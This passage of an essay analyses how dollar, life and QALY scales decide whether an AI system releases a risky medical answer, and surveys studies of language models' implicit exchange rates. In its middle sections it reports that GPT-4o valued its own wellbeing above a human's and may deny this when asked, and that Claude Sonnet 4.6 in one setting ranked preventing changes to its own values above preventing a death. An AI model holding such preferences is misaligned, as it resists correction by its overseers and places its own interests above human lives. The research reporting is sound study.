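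EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved when it sets pollution limits (ABC News, 2026). It could do so because in many cases the law doesn't let an agency base a rule on its cost-benefit total. But agencies rely heavily on that total to defend rules in public, as Resources for the Future points out.

W. Kip Viscusi, a Vanderbilt professor who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told reporters that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". According to Carrier Management, he also warned that the change would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations. An agency spokeswoman replied that not monetizing an effect was different from not considering it.

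She is right as a matter of logic, but a reader who sees a dollar figure for costs and only a list of illnesses for benefits will find the benefits hard to weigh. The agency also applied its concern about precision only to benefits. Resources for the Future counted six lines on cost uncertainty in the whole analysis, and noted that the agency had for decades published ranges for health benefits, along with estimates of how much of the benefit came from air that already met the standards.

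Uncertainty is also a weaker reason to leave out a benefit when the estimate is large. The agency had said that its 2024 standard for fine particles could return as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent. Even if that top estimate were 50 times too high, the benefits would still exceed the costs. Reporting a range instead of leaving the benefit blank would show this.

### A higher value for children, and a higher price for a QALY

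In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, issued guidance that set the value of a statistical life for people under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. The higher figure was for use in sensitivity analysis, which tests how a result changes when an input does. The Commission withdrew the guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to an older scale (Federal Register, 2026).

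The commission's reasons were partly about evidence. The doubling rested on a report that used four surveys of what people said they would pay, two of them conducted outside the United States and none about product safety. The commission also thought it odd for the value of protecting a person to halve on their 18th birthday. Other agencies use one value for all ages, and courts had recently struck down commission rules over flaws in their cost-benefit analysis. Finally, the commission worried that a special multiplier would look like "a thumb on the benefit-cost scale".

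Viscusi had opposed this doubling too, arguing with the economist Thomas Kniesner that an agency could pick whatever multiple made a weak rule look worthwhile. He was consistent, since he criticized one agency for raising the value of a life and the EPA for dropping it. The EPA's use of a lower value for people over 65 in 2003 had caused similar trouble, and agencies afterward avoided valuing older people less.

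Still, the commission could have kept the doubled value as a second figure beside the standard one. Thin evidence is a poor basis for a main estimate, but a sensitivity analysis shows what would follow if a doubtful number were true. The better objection is that nobody proposed a lower value for any group, so the test ran in only one direction. The notice suggests that the commission could favour children more openly by stating the priority as a policy and leaving the scale alone. Congress has gone further in some cases and waived the cost-benefit requirement.

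After a trade deal with the United States, the British government raised the cost-effectiveness threshold for medicines. NICE (2025) announced on 1 December that the threshold would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY from April 2026. The stated aim was to improve conditions for drug companies in the UK. NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, and it expected the change to add three to five approvals a year.

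A drug that costs £32,000 per QALY now has a better chance of approval, although it does no more for patients than before. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for an estimated £13,000, each QALY bought at £35,000 displaces about 2.7 others, up from 2.3 at £30,000.

The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) gives ministers the power to set the threshold range directly and removes NICE's duty to consult when they do. Of the 203 people and organisations who responded to the consultation, 76% opposed dropping the duty, and many feared political interference. The government answered that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. That is a fair reason to let elected politicians set the threshold, but it doesn't justify setting it without consultation.

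In the doctor's question, doubling the VSL for children would raise the harm to at most $568,000, even if the outbreak killed only children, and the system would still release the answer. A higher price per QALY makes no difference when harm and benefit are both measured in QALYs. Leaving one side without a dollar value has a far larger effect, because the other side then outweighs it whatever the facts are.

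### Exchange rates inside language models

If a developer sets no official scale and lets its model weigh benefit against harm, as Anthropic's constitution for Claude largely does, the model's pattern of choices determines how much harm it accepts for a given benefit. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such exchange rates in 23 language models.

They gave the models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. The only permitted replies were A and B. The researchers repeated each choice with the order reversed, then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ. The chance of choosing x over y is

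Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ converts the gap into a probability, with no gap giving 50%. The fit was good for large models. They also rarely chose in circles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, this happened in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of each good and fitted the curve U = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of units. If two goods have the same a, their exchange rate depends only on the difference in b. When a is 1, a difference of 2.3 means that ten units of the good with the lower b are worth one unit of the other. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing, measured in QALYs, above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such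 preferences when asked directly.

The shape of the curve should worry a developer as much as the rates between countries. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 life to 10,000 adds only four times as much value as going from 1 to 10. In an expected-harm calculation, the 9,999 extra lives count 1,111 times as much as the 9. A system that weighed outcomes logarithmically would give far too little weight to the rare, enormous events that make up most of the expected harm from dangerous answers.

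### Whether those rates are real

Later studies found that the broad ranking holds up better than the rates. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes and five models. They asked each model to choose while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and once with no such task. Mazeika and colleagues had tested whether their results held when the wording or language changed, but not when the model's task changed.

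The order of the outcomes stayed almost the same across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order, but the exchange rates changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Some shifts affected the comparisons that matter most for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to its own values above preventing a death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

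A 2.47-fold shift is almost exactly the margin by which the doctor's answer passed at the VSL, so a model could release an answer like hers in one setting and withhold it in another on the same facts. Trhlik and colleagues recommend that researchers report the settings they used whenever they make a claim about a model's values.

The forced choice may also produce preferences that a model would not otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked for their stated preferences, and they gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. If some options are on a par, we would expect such answers, and a format that allows only A or B would turn every tie into a ranking. The neutral answers might also just show that developers train models to avoid taking sides.

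Monetary values seem no more stable. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked six models how much money would make up for waiting, walking, hunger or pain, offering sums from €0.10 to €1,000. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models accepted modest amounts, while Claude and GPT-4o required much more. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) inferred models' willingness to pay from their choices as travel assistants, and the results changed with the persona and past choices that the researchers described. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single stable set of dollar values can reproduce models' numerical judgements and concluded that it cannot.

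Even a stable ranking need not affect what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models have consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

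Judges who couldn't see the offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the judges could detect better work. An incentive the researchers chose to be harmful made the work worse.

This is good evidence that the rankings don't act as goals that the models will work harder to reach. It is weaker evidence about refusals, where a model is deciding whether to help, not pursuing a reward. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' refusals and donation advice were in line with their measured preferences, but that results for task performance were mixed. A withholding rule consists of refusals, so the hidden exchange rates may matter there. None of these studies tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which could be more or less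 steady.

A developer can rely less on the model's own preferences by having it estimate only how many patients an answer would help and how much the answer would raise the risk of an outbreak. Ordinary software can then compare the two using published exchange rates. The model's estimates could still be biased, but reviewers could check a figure such as 0.05 deaths against evidence, which they can't do with a preference that changes with the writing task.

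### Fixing the scale before the question arrives

Someone who chooses the unit after seeing the doctor's question can reach either verdict and give a respectable reason for it. The developer can guard against this by publishing the unit, the discount rate and any extra weight for mass deaths before reviewing any answers, and by applying them to both benefit and harm. This rules out the two mistaken rows of the table.

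Fixing the scale in advance doesn't make it neutral. A developer that expects most medical questions to be about older patients knows that QALYs will make the benefits to those patients look smaller, and can bias the scale years ahead. The scale will also need changes as evidence improves, so the procedure for changing it matters as much as the first choice. A developer could require notice, outside review and a rerun of past verdicts under the new values. NICE did part of this when its threshold range rose, pausing appraisals of drugs that failed at the old threshold but might pass at the new one.

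Choosing who sets the scale is harder. Mazeika and colleagues propose a citizen assembly, a group chosen by lot to represent the public. They tested a simulated version, in which language models played citizens with profiles drawn from the US census. Training a small open model on the assembly's choices raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that developers can train a model towards a chosen set of values, but not what real people would choose.

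### Publishing more than one result

Under US government guidance on regulatory analysis, agencies should report full probability distributions where possible, with upper and lower bounds beside the central estimate. The EPA used to report separate estimates of deaths from fine particles, based on two major studies, and told readers not to average them because nobody knew which was more likely to be right. A developer could likewise report a verdict for each scale, for example that the doctor's answer passes when measured in deaths but fails when measured in QALYs.

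Such a report shows readers that the verdict depends on how much the patients' age should matter. They may be misled if they count the rows on each side. Four of the six rows in the table favour release, but two of those use the same scale and a third is a mistake. Anyone could create a majority by adding rows, such as life-years at a dozen discount rates above 2%. The developer should report only scales that rest on different moral or factual claims, and say which claim separates them.

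Break-even values are more useful here than a longer table because they let reviewers debate particular facts and values instead of units. Reviewers can ask whether the answer's information about drug resistance is worth a tenth of a QALY, or whether a death in an outbreak is 2.5 times as bad as one in a hospital. Many people who have no opinion about the VSL have one about how outbreak deaths compare with hospital deaths.

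Testing one number at a time can make a verdict look safer than it is, however. At the VSL, the answer survives a weight of 1.6 on mass deaths, and it also survives if the rise in probability is 3.2 in a million instead of 2. It fails if both are true, because the harm becomes 0.032 × 1.6, or about 0.051 deaths, against a benefit of 0.05. Reviewers who doubt two inputs should vary them together. In QALYs, with a weight m on mass deaths and knowledge worth k, the system releases the answer if

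0.5 + k > 0.6 × m.

If a reviewer gives mass deaths no extra weight, k has to exceed 0.1 to justify releasing the answer. With a weight of 2.5, k has to exceed 1, so the knowledge has to provide ten times as much benefit.

### Acting only when every reasonable scale agrees

The most cautious safeguard extends the rule for a range of exchange rates to whole scales, so the default applies unless every reasonable scale leads to the same verdict. If deaths and QALYs are the only two scales, the default applies to the doctor's answer, because its 2 in a million lies between the two scales' thresholds of 1.7 and 5 in a million.

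This works well for answers with lopsided effects, which may be most of them, and where the unit cancels, as when an answer helps both sides of the same attack. But the rule gives a lot of power to whoever draws up the list of scales. If the default is to withhold, a person who wants fewer answers released only needs to get one severe scale added. Adding QALYs with a 2.5-fold weight on mass deaths would lower the point at which release is safe from 1.7 to about 0.7 in a million. Adding a lenient scale wouldn't lead to more answers being released, because any disagreement between scales would still mean withholding.

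Reviewers could limit this problem by setting conditions that a scale must meet before they use it. A scale should give an outcome the same weight whether an answer would cause it or prevent it. Its supporters should be able to defend it without mentioning the answer under review, and they should accept its results in other cases. A reviewer who gives mass deaths a weight of 2.5 when refusing the doctor should give the same weight to mass deaths that a vaccine would prevent. That weight would then make the system release more answers about pandemic preparation, so people who proposed it only to block answers would have a reason to drop it.
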